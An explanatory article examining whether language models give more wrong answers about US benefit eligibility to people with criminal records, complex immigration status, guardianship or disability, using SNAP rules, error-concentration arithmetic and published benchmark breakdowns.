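# Do language models make more errors for people in unusual legal situations?

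## How eligibility law treats unusual situations

An eligibility rule is a legal rule that decides who may receive a benefit, hold a status or exercise a right. These rules determine whether a family gets help with food, for example, or whether a citizen may vote. Some people now ask chatbots, which run on large language models, about their eligibility. For most people, the main part of the rule gives the answer. It may not for someone with a criminal conviction, an unusual immigration status, a guardian or a disability, whose correct answer can be the opposite of the usual one.

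Eligibility rules tend to have a default that covers most people and exceptions that change the outcome for people with some stated characteristic. States, and sometimes counties, add their own variants, and all of these rules apply only from a certain date.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance programme, formerly called food stamps, has all of these parts. It served an average of 42.4 million people a month in fiscal year 2025, at about $188 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). Congress sets the framework, and the federal government currently pays the full cost of the benefits. The Food and Nutrition Administration, part of the US Department of Agriculture, authorises and oversees the shops that accept them. State agencies, of which there are 53 counting the District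 of Columbia, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, take the applications and decide who qualifies. *State Options Report* (McConnell, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), written for the department, lists 43 agencies that run the programme themselves and ten, including California and North Carolina, that leave that to regions, districts or counties.

For example, two 40-year-olds with the same income can get different results in a state that keeps the federal income limits. Each lives alone on $1,800 a month, none of it wages, and pays $1,100 for rent and utilities. This example ignores the rules on savings and work. By default, a person living alone must have a gross income of at most $1,729 and a net income (what remains after certain deductions) of at most $1,330. The first person's gross income is too high, so they get nothing. The second has a disability, and households with a disabled member do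 not have to meet the gross income limit. After the standard deduction of $217 and a deduction of about $308 for high housing costs, the second person's net income is roughly $1,275, which is low enough to qualify for the minimum benefit of $25 a month.

As of June 2026, 29 jurisdictions had used an option to raise the gross limit to twice the poverty line. The first person would also pass the gross test in those jurisdictions. The dollar figures apply only from October 2026 to September 2027.

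Some legal changes affect more than a threshold. SNAP limits many adults who are not working or training at least 20 hours a week to three months of benefits in three years. Veterans, homeless people and young adults who had left foster care were exempt from that limit until July 2025, when a budget law removed the exemptions. The report by McConnell and colleagues, published the following month with data from October 2024, still describes those exemptions. An official document that is correct for its reference date can therefore be wrong for somebody applying today. Richardson (2026), in *USDA*, reported from the department's figures that 5.3 million fewer people received SNAP in April 2026 than in September 2025. New work requirements had taken effect in February, but the totals cannot show how much of the fall they caused.

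### The federal ban for drug felonies

One SNAP exception is much harsher, and it involves nearly every complication an eligibility question can have. Congress passed it in the welfare reform of August 1996, and it is now section 862a of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Denial of assistance and benefits for certain drug-related convictions*. A person with a state or federal conviction loses eligibility for SNAP, and for cash assistance to needy families, if the offence is a felony under the law of the jurisdiction involved and the possession, use or distribution of a controlled substance is an element of it, meaning something the prosecution has to prove. The ban does not apply to a drug misdemeanour, or to a burglary committed to pay for drugs, because drugs are not an element of burglary. The section sets no end date, so the ban is for life.

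Even the word "felony" sometimes needs defining, because New Jersey grades its crimes by degree and does not use the label. North Carolina's health department therefore needs a separate rule for people with New Jersey convictions. Under NCDHHS's manual for caseworkers, *FNS 270 Controlled Substance Felons* (2021), a drug-related crime in New Jersey counts as a felony if the sentence was a year or more in prison.

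The ban does not cover convictions for conduct on or before 22 August 1996. Congress reworded the clause in 1997 so that the date of the conduct counts, not the date of conviction. Someone who sold drugs in July 1996 and was convicted in 1998 is therefore not banned. McConnell and colleagues' one-sentence summary of the rule puts the date at the end of a phrase about people "convicted" of an offence, so a reader could easily mistake it for the date of conviction.

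When the agency counts household members, it leaves out the disqualified person but still counts that person's income. Suppose a parent and two children have $400 a month in net income. They would normally receive $688, which is the three-person maximum of $808 less 30 percent of the $400. If the parent has a disqualifying conviction, the maximum drops to the two-person figure of $562, the $400 still counts, and the family receives $442. If a chatbot told this parent "you cannot get SNAP," that would be true of the parent but badly misleading, because the children can still get benefits.

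A state legislature may exempt any or all of the people domiciled in the state from the federal ban, provided its law refers specifically to the federal section, or it may shorten the ban. McConnell and colleagues found that, as of 1 October 2024, 28 of the 53 agencies had no disqualification, 24 had a modified one, and only South Carolina kept the lifetime ban. The ban is therefore an exception to SNAP's default, and a state's opt-out is an exception to that exception. The federal text alone gives the full answer only in South Carolina. The Congressional Research Service primer lists drug-related felonies among automatic disqualifications and does not mention opt-outs at that point. This is correct as a statement of federal law, but it would give the wrong answer to a reader in Virginia, which has opted out.

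The rules vary widely among states with a "modified" ban. Some apply the ban only to sales, while others require drug testing, treatment or compliance with parole. Missouri disqualifies people unless they meet an exception, which caseworkers check using a special worksheet, according to the Missouri Family Support Division's *SNAP Felony Drug Convictions*. North Carolina makes an exception for Class H and Class I felonies, the state's two lowest grades. People with those convictions can regain eligibility six months after their release if they also meet a further condition, according to NCDHHS's training slides, *Controlled Substance Felons* (2023). Higher-grade felonies disqualify people permanently, which explains the headline of Crumpler (2026), *A drug conviction can mean a lifetime without SNAP in North Carolina*, even though the federal report classifies the state as "modified".

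The same conviction can affect SNAP eligibility differently depending on where the applicant lives. For example, a man's 2012 North Carolina conviction for selling heroin, a Class G felony, has no bearing on his SNAP application while he lives in Virginia. If he moves to North Carolina, he is permanently ineligible, and he would also be ineligible in South Carolina. If the conviction had been for a Class H felony, North Carolina could have restored his eligibility after the waiting period, but South Carolina still could not.

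The federal ban was still law in November 2026, when the Congressional Research Service listed it. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) compared the two farm bills then before Congress and found that neither would change SNAP's household eligibility rules, which implies that neither would lift the ban. State rules can change more easily, since a single state statute is enough. The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4801* (2025) would opt South Carolina, the last state with a lifetime ban, out of the federal rule entirely. The bill was with a House committee in January 2026.

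A criminal case can affect food assistance even when it doesn't involve a drug felony. Federal law requires people convicted of certain crimes to comply with the terms of their sentences in order to receive SNAP. *Hunger as punishment* (2026), a briefing from the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, describes a patchwork of statutes and administrative choices that limits access for some people on probation. In testimony to Connecticut legislators, the group counted 39 states with some such barrier. That count includes states that have no actual bar but ask about probation on the application form, which may discourage people who qualify.

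### Four groups, and two meanings of "rare"

A criminal record can make an otherwise eligible person ineligible, as the drug ban does, and in many states a conviction also suspends the right to vote. A complicated immigration status, such as a pending asylum claim or temporary protection from deportation, can rule out SNAP even for someone lawfully in the country. Guardianship, a court order that gives another person the power to make decisions for an adult, can take away that adult's right to vote in some states. Disability more often helps the applicant. It removes SNAP's gross income test, and people whom a medical professional certifies as unfit for work are exempt from the three-month limit.

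Calling the four situations rare would be ambiguous, because it could mean that the provision takes up only a few lines in a manual of hundreds of pages or that it applies to few people. A provision can be rare in the first sense but not the second. SNAP's work requirements, for example, read like the general rule, and the exemptions like minor exceptions. Yet in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's tabulation, children, people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities made up 62.9 percent of SNAP participants, and most of them were exempt. "Edge case" will therefore mean a situation whose correct answer depends on an exception, or on several rules interacting, however many people are in it.

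How many people are in it is a separate question, and for these four groups the available answers range from decent to poor.

Disability has the best data, but estimates vary with who runs the survey and how. The Census Bureau estimates from its American Community Survey that roughly 45 million people of all ages, between 13 and 14 percent of the population, have a disability. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated from a telephone survey that more than 70 million adults had one in 2022. Neither survey uses SNAP's definition. About 4.0 million SNAP participants, a tenth of the total, counted as disabled in the programme's 2024 data, which leave out disabled people who never applied.

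No national register counts each person with a criminal record only once. The sociologist Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 19 million people, or 8 percent of adults, had a felony conviction as of 2010. This figure is old but still the one usually cited. Counts that include arrests and misdemeanours run to 70 million or more, partly because one person can have files in several states. The SNAP drug ban could affect far fewer people than either figure, since whether it applies depends on the offence, the date of the conduct and the state of residence.

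No agency counts people with "complicated immigration status". The closest available figure is the size of the unauthorised population, which the Pew Research Center estimated at 14 million in 2023 and the Department of Homeland Security at about 11 million at the start of 2022. Pew's total includes about 6 million people with some protection from deportation, and the rules are often hardest to apply to them. Both estimates predate the enforcement drive of 2025, so the current number may well be different.

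The guardianship figure is by far the least reliable of the four estimates. The National Center for State Courts has put the number of adults under guardianship at about 1.3 million, but many state courts cannot report how many open cases they have. Researchers at the same organisation had earlier given a "best guess" of 1.5 million, with a plausible range from under 1 million to over 3 million. An error of that size would affect any later claim about how many people a wrong answer reaches. Adding the four totals together would also count many people more than once, because the groups overlap. Most adults under guardianship, for example, also have a disability.

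### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot can answer an eligibility question without access to the statute, using only what it learned from its training text. It replies by generating a likely continuation of the conversation. Its accuracy on South Carolina's drug ban therefore depends on how much text about that rule it was trained on, and on whether the rule has changed since that text was collected.

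The alternative is web search. The model writes search queries, software runs them and returns pages, and the model bases its reply on those pages and its training. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of language models on SNAP questions from a company that evaluates AI systems, identifies two gaps that search can help fill: thin coverage of a particular state or county in the training text, and rules that changed after training. However, the page that search finds may be official but out of date. A model that found the 2025 *State Options Report* would get Virginia's drug rule right but could then tell a homeless veteran about an exemption that no longer exists. Search also can't supply a fact that the user left out, such as the grade of the felony.

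It is hard to establish how many people ask chatbots such questions, or what share of applicants rely on AI-written answers. Vals AI states that SNAP clients "are already turning to" ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools, but it offers no survey or usage count. The claim is still plausible. The company notes that phone waits at state offices routinely exceed an hour, and that Google now builds its Gemini model into search results, so a person can receive an AI-written answer without opening a chatbot.

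## What it would mean for errors to concentrate, and how an average can hide it

The claim that errors concentrate on people in unusual legal situations could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim that errors concentrate could be about the type of question, meaning that models are less accurate on exceptions than on default rules. Models would then give more wrong answers to a question about a drug felony in North Carolina than to one about the ordinary income limit, whether the person asking is the applicant, a social worker or a reporter.

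The claim that errors concentrate could be about the asker, meaning that a model answers the same question worse for some people than for others. The law and the facts stay the same, and only the signs of who is writing change, such as dialect or a line of biography. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that two open models changed some of their answers about benefits and legal rights depending on the user's ethnicity and gender, though the study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models were less accurate for users presented as less educated or less fluent in English.

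The claim could also mean that the same mistake hurts some people more than others. A wrong "no" may only inconvenience someone with savings, while someone without savings may go a month without enough food because of it.

A model could make errors at the same rate for everyone, and the claim about how much harm errors do might still hold. A model could also answer questions about guardianship law very badly, but equally badly for everyone who asks. In real conversations, the effect of the topic is hard to separate from the effect of who is asking, because people under guardianship are probably more likely than others to ask about it.

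Separating the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its language requires a test that varies both. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of what models know about Nigeria, does this with questions about Nigeria, the United States and Britain in English, Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In English, models scored 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries, but in Yorùbá the gap was only 16 points. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on the American and British questions and by 9 on the Nigerian ones. Subject and language both affected scores, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Comparing only English questions about America with Yorùbá questions about Nigeria would have shown one large gap, with no way to tell how much came from each. An eligibility test could copy this design by asking both default and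 exception questions in the words of several kinds of user.

### Shares of questions and shares of errors

Average accuracy is the share of all test questions that a model gets right. Subgroup accuracy is the same figure for the questions that concern one group only. The average is a weighted sum of the subgroup figures:

average accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a is a group's accuracy and w is its share of the questions. A group with w = 0.05 can change the average by at most five percentage points, even if its accuracy drops from 100% to zero.

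The concentration ratio is a group's share of all errors divided by its share of all questions. A ratio above 1 means the group has a larger share of the errors than of the questions. The ratio also equals the group's error rate divided by the average error rate. If the group accounts for a share w of the questions and has error rate e, and the average error rate is E, then its share of the errors is we/E, and dividing by w leaves e/E.

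Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, of which 9,500 are ordinary and 500 are edge cases. It gets 5 percent of the ordinary questions wrong (475 errors) and 30 percent of the edge cases wrong (150 errors). Its average error rate is 6.25 percent. Edge cases make up 5 percent of the questions but 24 percent of the errors, so their share of errors is 4.8 times their share of questions.

Now the developer improves the model on ordinary questions only, reducing its error rate on them to 2 percent. The model still gets the same 150 edge cases wrong, and they now make up 44 percent of its errors. But the average error rate drops to 3.4 percent, which looks like a large improvement. The table adds two more versions of the model.

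| Version of the model | Ordinary errors | Edge-case errors | Average error | Edge cases' share of errors | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 30% | 6.25% | 24% | 4.8 |
| Better on ordinary questions only | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 44% | 8.8 |
| Better on both | 2% | 15% | 2.65% | 28% | 5.7 |
| Better on ordinary questions, worse on edge cases | 2% | 60% | 4.9% | 61% | 12.2 |

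The ratio can be misleading without the error rates. In the third version, people with unusual cases get half as many wrong answers as in the original, but the ratio rises because errors on ordinary questions fell even more. The fourth version is the worrying one, because its average error rate is lower than the original's even though its edge-case errors have doubled.

### Failures inside a good score

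The best-known evidence of this problem comes from radiology. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The data contain subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a good overall score can hide failure on one of them.

Their most striking example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It seems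 the model had partly learned to spot the treatment. Because 80 percent of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected treated patients and hid the model's worse performance on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

The same team re-examined a model that detects hip fractures. The model caught 98.1 percent of 643 fractures but only 90.0 percent of the 38 subtle ones. It therefore missed 10 percent of the subtle fractures and 1.9 percent overall, a concentration ratio of about 5.3, which is close to the ratio in the invented example above. This ratio is based on roughly four missed subtle fractures, though the team found the difference statistically significant.

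Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they may leave one out. Someone can read through the errors looking for a pattern, but a rare pattern is easy to miss. Software can group similar cases. This worked for the chest drains, which appeared in 84 percent of one low-error cluster and 17 percent of a high-error one. It did not usefully separate the subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

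Listing the subgroups in advance should be easier in eligibility law than in radiology, because statutes and caseworker manuals list the exceptions. Anyone who has read the federal drug-felony ban knows to label questions by offence, date of conduct and state. Combinations of exceptions are easier to overlook. The labels also need to describe the legal facts, not just the person. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that standard labels such as age and sex often show only small gaps because they miss the main causes of poor performance. Similarly, a breakdown of SNAP answers by age and sex could show only small gaps even if most answers about drug felonies were wrong.

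Once the labels exist, the remedy in principle is simply to assess and report a system's performance separately for different groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this disaggregated evaluation and gives an extreme example of why it is needed. In a dataset with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system gets every A case right and every B case wrong. Its accuracy is 90 percent, but group B's concentration ratio is 10, the highest possible for a group of that size.

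Barocas and colleagues also recommend checking combinations of groups. In their example, *Gender Shades*, three commercial systems that classified faces by gender had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women or darker-skinned people overall. A voter with both a guardian and a felony conviction might face a similar problem. Reporting accuracy instead of error rates can also make a large difference look minor, since a rise in accuracy from 95 to 98 percent cuts errors by more than half. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US standards institute NIST that readers stop noticing differences between numbers in the high nineties.

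*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a breakdown of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which an overall score of 54 percent combined topic scores ranging from 27 to 74 percent. The paper's own method uses concepts extracted from a model's internal activity to search automatically for weak spots in models and gaps in tests. It found 314 concepts, some of them legal, that were missing altogether from a suite of ten benchmarks, about 1 percent of the total. The method can only find gaps in concepts it has extracted, so it could miss an obscure legal exception.

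*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of models with nearly the same average score. The typical pair differed by 1.24 points overall but by 4.5 to 5 points when compared category by category. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden subgroups among a model's errors at spotting toxic comments. On several subgroups, their best methods achieved competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the labels marking which comments belong to the subgroup.

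These studies compare topics, skills or kinds of comment. They show that a language model's average can conceal large differences, but they don't show that models do especially badly on legal exceptions. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) provide slightly closer evidence in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of how models handle facts that rarely appear in their training text. They report that models can do well on bar exam questions and still often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

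### Why common questions cannot reveal the gap

The easiest way to build an eligibility benchmark is to collect the questions people ask most. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can misstate average accuracy, using tests of the search systems that fetch documents for language models. If a group's true share of questions is w, its share of the test is v, and the system's accuracy on its questions is a, the average is off by the sum of (v − w)a over all groups. When a group is missing from the test, v is zero, and adding more questions from other groups doesn't fix that.

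In the invented example, a benchmark with only ordinary questions would show 95 percent accuracy, while the true average is 93.75 percent. Adding more ordinary questions would not close this 1.25-point gap. A test with no edge cases can therefore get the average almost right while giving no estimate of edge-case accuracy, so a believable average does not show that the test covers everyone.

Real benchmarks have such gaps. In NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents with test queries, Klearman and colleagues found 26 topic clusters that held 17.3 percent of the documents but only 1.1 percent of the queries. One cluster, on immune cells, had 122 documents and a single query. Search systems also tended to do worse in the thinly covered clusters. These figures don't measure neglected demand, because the number of documents on a topic is not the number of people who need it. Someone writing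 an eligibility test could check for similar gaps by comparing the questions with the provisions in a state's manual.

A random sample of real questions would include some edge cases, but too few to estimate their error rate precisely. At the rate in the example, two hundred questions would include about ten edge cases, and three wrong answers out of ten are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

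The usual solution is to oversample the rare cases and then weight each group by its real share when computing the average. A test with 500 ordinary questions and 500 edge cases gives a decent estimate for each group. Its raw average would be 82.5 percent, which doesn't describe any real population, but weighting the two groups by 0.95 and 0.05 recovers the population average of 93.75 percent.

The correction can change which model looks best. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) applies it to money laundering, using a small test set drawn from data in which about 0.12 percent of transactions are illicit. Qwen3.5-397B scored highest on the small set, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B ranked first after weighting. The paper cautions that these orderings do not establish how the models would rank on the full population.

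### In defence of averages

The average error rate is still useful. If the weights match what people really ask, it is the chance that a randomly chosen question gets a wrong answer, which matters to a state agency that can afford only one chatbot. Moving from the first version in the table to the second prevents 285 wrong answers and makes nobody worse off, so it would be unreasonable to reject the second version because its concentration ratio is higher.

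But the argument depends on the weights, and we have little evidence for choosing them. People covered by the default can often find the answer in a table, so edge cases may well be more common among chatbot questions than among applicants. If edge cases were 20 percent of questions instead of 5, the original model's average error rate would be 10 percent.

The argument also fails when a model gets better for most people by getting worse for a few. The fourth version has a better average than the first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares a plain average, which favours frequent cases, with an average that counts each group equally and with a report on the worst-off group. It concludes that none of these is always correct and that the choice should depend on what the number is meant to estimate. An agency that wants to know its total number of wrong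 answers needs the plain average, but a legal aid office for people leaving prison would learn little from it.

Some averages are good summaries. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly 36 models performed across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then recalculated the scores after removing questions from over-represented parts. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. We can't tell whether an eligibility test's average is a good summary without breaking it down.

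The other defence is that results for small groups are too noisy to publish. Small groups do give noisy results. Ponak, in *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, spread a pilot of 30 SNAP questions over at least five topics, so one answer could move a typical topic's score by 17 points or more. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, partly address this with a method from survey statistics. They combine each group's own result with a prediction based on all the groups. The group's own result gets the weight σ²/(σ² + d), where d is its sampling variance and σ² is the variance in true group results that the prediction doesn't explain. A group with few questions has a large d, so its estimate relies more on the prediction. On a language model benchmark and on a set of conversations graded by users, this method did better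 than estimates that used each group's data alone.

But if models really do make many more errors on guardianship questions than on the rest, smoothing would hide part of the gap by pulling the guardianship estimate towards the others, unless the prediction used for smoothing already allowed for the difference. Writing more guardianship questions is safer, and benchmark developers can do that.

Collecting complaints about wrong answers is not a substitute. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, and the resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew.

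### Are edge cases just harder?

Even a large, well-measured gap could be due to general difficulty rather than anything specific to exceptions. Edge-case questions tend to be longer and involve more rules, and experienced caseworkers probably get more of them wrong too.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups with different mixes of cases. They suggest reweighting the whole population to match a group's mix before comparing the two. A simplified version compares edge cases with reweighted ordinary questions. Suppose 95 percent of ordinary questions depend on a single provision and have an error rate of 4 percent, while the other 5 percent need several provisions and have an error rate of 24 percent.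 The average error rate is then 5 percent, as before. Suppose also that 80 percent of the edge cases need several provisions. Ordinary questions with that mix would have an error rate of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 24, or 20 percent. Difficulty would therefore account for 15 points of the 25-point gap, and 10 points would remain.

The raw gap is the right comparison for measuring what people experience. In the example, someone with an edge case is six times as likely to get a wrong answer, whatever the cause, and that is enough to justify a warning to users. Testing whether exceptions cause errors beyond those explained by the number of rules involved requires the reweighted gap.

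A matched pair of test questions, which differ in only one legally relevant fact, better isolates the effect of the exception. For example, if a South Carolina resident was convicted in 1998 of a felony drug sale, the federal ban does not apply if the sale was in July 1996, but it lasts for life if the sale was in September 1996. The two questions are equally long and need the same rules. A model that ignores the date will give the same answer to both and be right once, so the pair should count as correct only if both answers are correct.

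Barocas and colleagues point out that any test that holds other conditions constant can miss differences that depend on those conditions. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss that gap. Pairs of short, tidy questions could also miss errors that occur only when the decisive fact appears deep in a long story.

Giving the same questions to caseworkers would test whether edge cases are harder for everyone. If the caseworkers' error rate also rose from 5 to 30 percent, the models would have no special weakness. Exam designers use a more refined check, called differential item functioning, to look for questions that are harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to translated benchmarks. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems,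 an average of 48.3 percent of the tested items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The same analysis could compare models with caseworkers and identify the exceptions that are unusually hard for models.

Adjusting for difficulty can also go too far. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their reweighting cannot always distinguish a badly fitted model from a hard set of cases, and that when two groups barely overlap, the adjustment can explain away the whole difference. Edge cases and default questions come close to overlapping this little, because many edge cases arise from several rules interacting, and few default questions are as complicated.

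Their argument also concerns predictions of uncertain outcomes, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, which even an ideal model must sometimes get wrong. An eligibility question that includes all the relevant facts usually has one correct answer, so a better model could close even the part of the gap caused by harder questions.

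## What tests of benefits and immigration questions have found

Most tests of language models on benefits and immigration questions report one score per model, and a few add a breakdown by topic. Topic is only a rough guide to whether a question involves an exception, because the answer to an income question can depend on the applicant's disability, and a disability question can be simple. The published results therefore hint at where errors occur, but none measures the gap for all four groups.

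### SNAP questions by topic

Vals AI first published its Public Benefits Bench in June 2026. It contains 459 scenarios, such as someone in Indiana asking whether a one-time work bonus affects their SNAP eligibility. Each scenario has its own list of criteria for a good answer, which SNAP policy experts validated. The published scores come from 230 randomly chosen scenarios, and the models could search the web and ask the user questions. On the leaderboard of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 50 models with 76.93 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second with 74.90 percent. The lowest score was 41.41 percent.

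These scores are percentages of rubric criteria met, so they don't measure how many users would get a wrong answer. Vals AI's June summary nevertheless described the top model as giving correct answers 71.7 percent of the time. In a sample conversation the company published, a user asked how long unused benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The model explained the two methods that federal rules allow, could not find out which one Missouri uses, and advised the user to plan for the stricter one. It met three of the five criteria, or 60 percent, although a user who followed this advice would have lost nothing. Another model could also score 60 percent while wrongly telling someone that they are ineligible.

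Vals AI also published topic scores for the models in its June study. It later revised the benchmark and published new scores, averaged across 12 models instead of 13. The table shows scores for some of the topics in both versions.

| Topic | Questions | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student eligibility | 10 | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Disability | 4 | 61.1% | 64.5% |
| Work requirements | 33 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
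| Household composition | 22 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Income | 43 | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Citizenship and alien status | 6 | 52.6% | 51.7% |
| Fraud | 6 | 45.2% | 41.5% |
| All topics | 230 | 56.3% | 58.4% |

In the revised version, the citizenship score is 6.7 points below the average and the disability score is 6.1 points above it, so the concentration ratios are about 1.16 and 0.85. These scores are based on only ten questions, six on citizenship and four on disability. A single citizenship question can move that topic's score by almost 17 points, more than twice its gap from the average. Averaging over a dozen models doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered the same questions. The first version doesn't independently confirm the results either, because each topic has the same number of questions in both versions and they are probably the same questions.

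The size of the gap also depends on which topics are compared. Models scored only three points higher on income, the largest and most ordinary topic, than on citizenship. They did better on student eligibility than on most other topics, even though SNAP excludes most people who study at least half-time in higher education unless they meet one of several exemptions.

Vals AI weighted the benchmark toward problems that SNAP clients often have, so the number of questions on a topic is a crude measure of how common it is. Thirteen of the 23 topics have six questions or fewer. Weighted by number of questions, the average score is 59.0 percent on these small topics and 58.7 percent on the ten larger ones. In the first version, the figures were 56.3 and 56.6 percent. Models therefore did about equally well on common and uncommon topics, which is evidence against the idea that they make more errors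 on rarely asked subjects. The scores don't show whether models do worse on the exceptions within a topic.

The low score on fraud is easy to over-interpret because it covers few questions. Models scored 74.2 percent on the four questions that Vals AI labelled "overpayment", the second-highest score of any topic. This conflicts with Vals AI's statement that models do badly on both overpayments and fraud. Vals AI suggests that this is partly because such questions come up less often, which leaves less text to learn from.

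None of the topic names refers to criminal records or guardianship. The "expungement" topic is about removing unused SNAP benefits from a payment card, as in the Missouri example, rather than the word's usual meaning of clearing a criminal record. The fraud topic is about fraud within SNAP. The set could include a question about a drug conviction under another label, but Vals AI gives no score for such questions.

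Vals AI's experts observed that accuracy falls when a question combines several rules, such as who counts as part of the household, which deductions apply and what income limit the state sets. Many edge cases combine rules in this way, so the observation is the benchmark's most direct support for the idea that errors concentrate on them. But the company published no separate score for these questions, so the size of the drop is unknown.

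The experts also found that models performed poorly when the answer depended on state or local office procedures. But models scored almost as well in states where counties or regions run SNAP (a median of 57.9 percent across nine states) as in states that run the programme themselves (59.9 percent across 33). Vals AI's explanation is that the locally run states include very populous ones, such as California and New York, which may appear more often in the models' training data.

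All these topic results describe models from the June study. Vals AI runs newer models through the same questions but hasn't updated the breakdown by topic, so we don't know whether Claude Opus 5 does worse on citizenship than on disability. The company acknowledges that the benchmark has too few questions on citizenship and immigration, and only a handful of any kind for many states. It also hopes to label questions by how much is at stake, since a wrong answer about office hours matters less than one about eligibility.

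### The 2025 rules for noncitizens

The low citizenship score may be related to a recent change in the law. The July 2025 budget law that removed the work-rule exemptions for veterans and homeless people also narrowed the list of noncitizens who can get SNAP. The list had included refugees, people granted asylum and several other groups admitted on humanitarian grounds. Section 10108 of the law limits it to lawful permanent residents (green card holders), certain entrants from Cuba and Haiti, and people who live in the United States under its compacts with Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau. Undocumented immigrants did not qualify before or after the change.

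A refugee therefore loses eligibility but can regain it by becoming a permanent resident. Most adults with green cards have to wait five years before they can receive SNAP, but former refugees do not, under guidance the Department of Agriculture issued in December 2025. Children under 18 with green cards don't have to wait either.

These rules make two opposite mistakes likely. A model that relies on text from before July 2025 would wrongly answer that a refugee without a green card qualifies for SNAP. A model that relies only on the headline that refugees lost SNAP would wrongly answer that a former refugee with a green card doesn't qualify. A test that asked only about current refugees would miss the second mistake.

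Vals AI reports that models scored lower on average on questions about the 2025 law, including those on immigrant eligibility, but not on questions about the new work requirements. The company suspects the difference reflects how much people have written about each change. The work requirements received wide public discussion, which recent models may have seen in training. The immigrant rules seem to have received much less.

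This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Work requirements scored about eight points higher than citizenship, but the citizenship score rests on six questions. Vals AI points out that work requirements ranked in the upper half of topics. They were seventh of 23 in the first version but only 14th in the revised one, just above the average. The company also didn't measure how much text exists about either subject. The models could search the web in this part of the test, so a shortage of training text would explain the gap only if they also failed to find or use the official guidance. The immigrant rules may simply be harder to apply, because the answer depends on a person's current status, their previous status and the date.

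### Smaller and older SNAP tests

Ponak's pilot comes closest to comparing SNAP edge cases with ordinary ones, but it describes the difference without giving numbers. Experts validated its 30 questions, and each reference answer came from federal regulations or federal and state guidance. The rubric covered accuracy, adherence to policy, completeness, safety and tone. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small and now old.

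Ponak found that these models generally did well on basic income limits, standard deductions and simple households. They did worse on recent changes in the law and on distinguishing federal rules from state variants. They also struggled with what Ponak calls "layered edge cases", which included families with mixed immigration status and refugees who had become permanent residents. In a mixed-status family, or one where a parent has a drug conviction, the children may qualify even though a parent does not.

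Another of Ponak's difficult cases concerns older people. SNAP's general work requirements stop at 60, but the three-month limit on benefits for people who aren't working enough now applies through age 64. A 62-year-old without a job is therefore exempt from the first rule but may still lose benefits under the second. The answer is unusual even though the person's situation is fairly ordinary, so a test limited to the four groups would leave this case out.

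Another small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, averaged around 40 percent without access to policy documents. Ponak calls this an early baseline. The article gives no separate figures for simple and complex questions, so readers can't calculate a concentration ratio. From the article, a gap between the two seems likely in these small models, but it could have been 10 points or 50.

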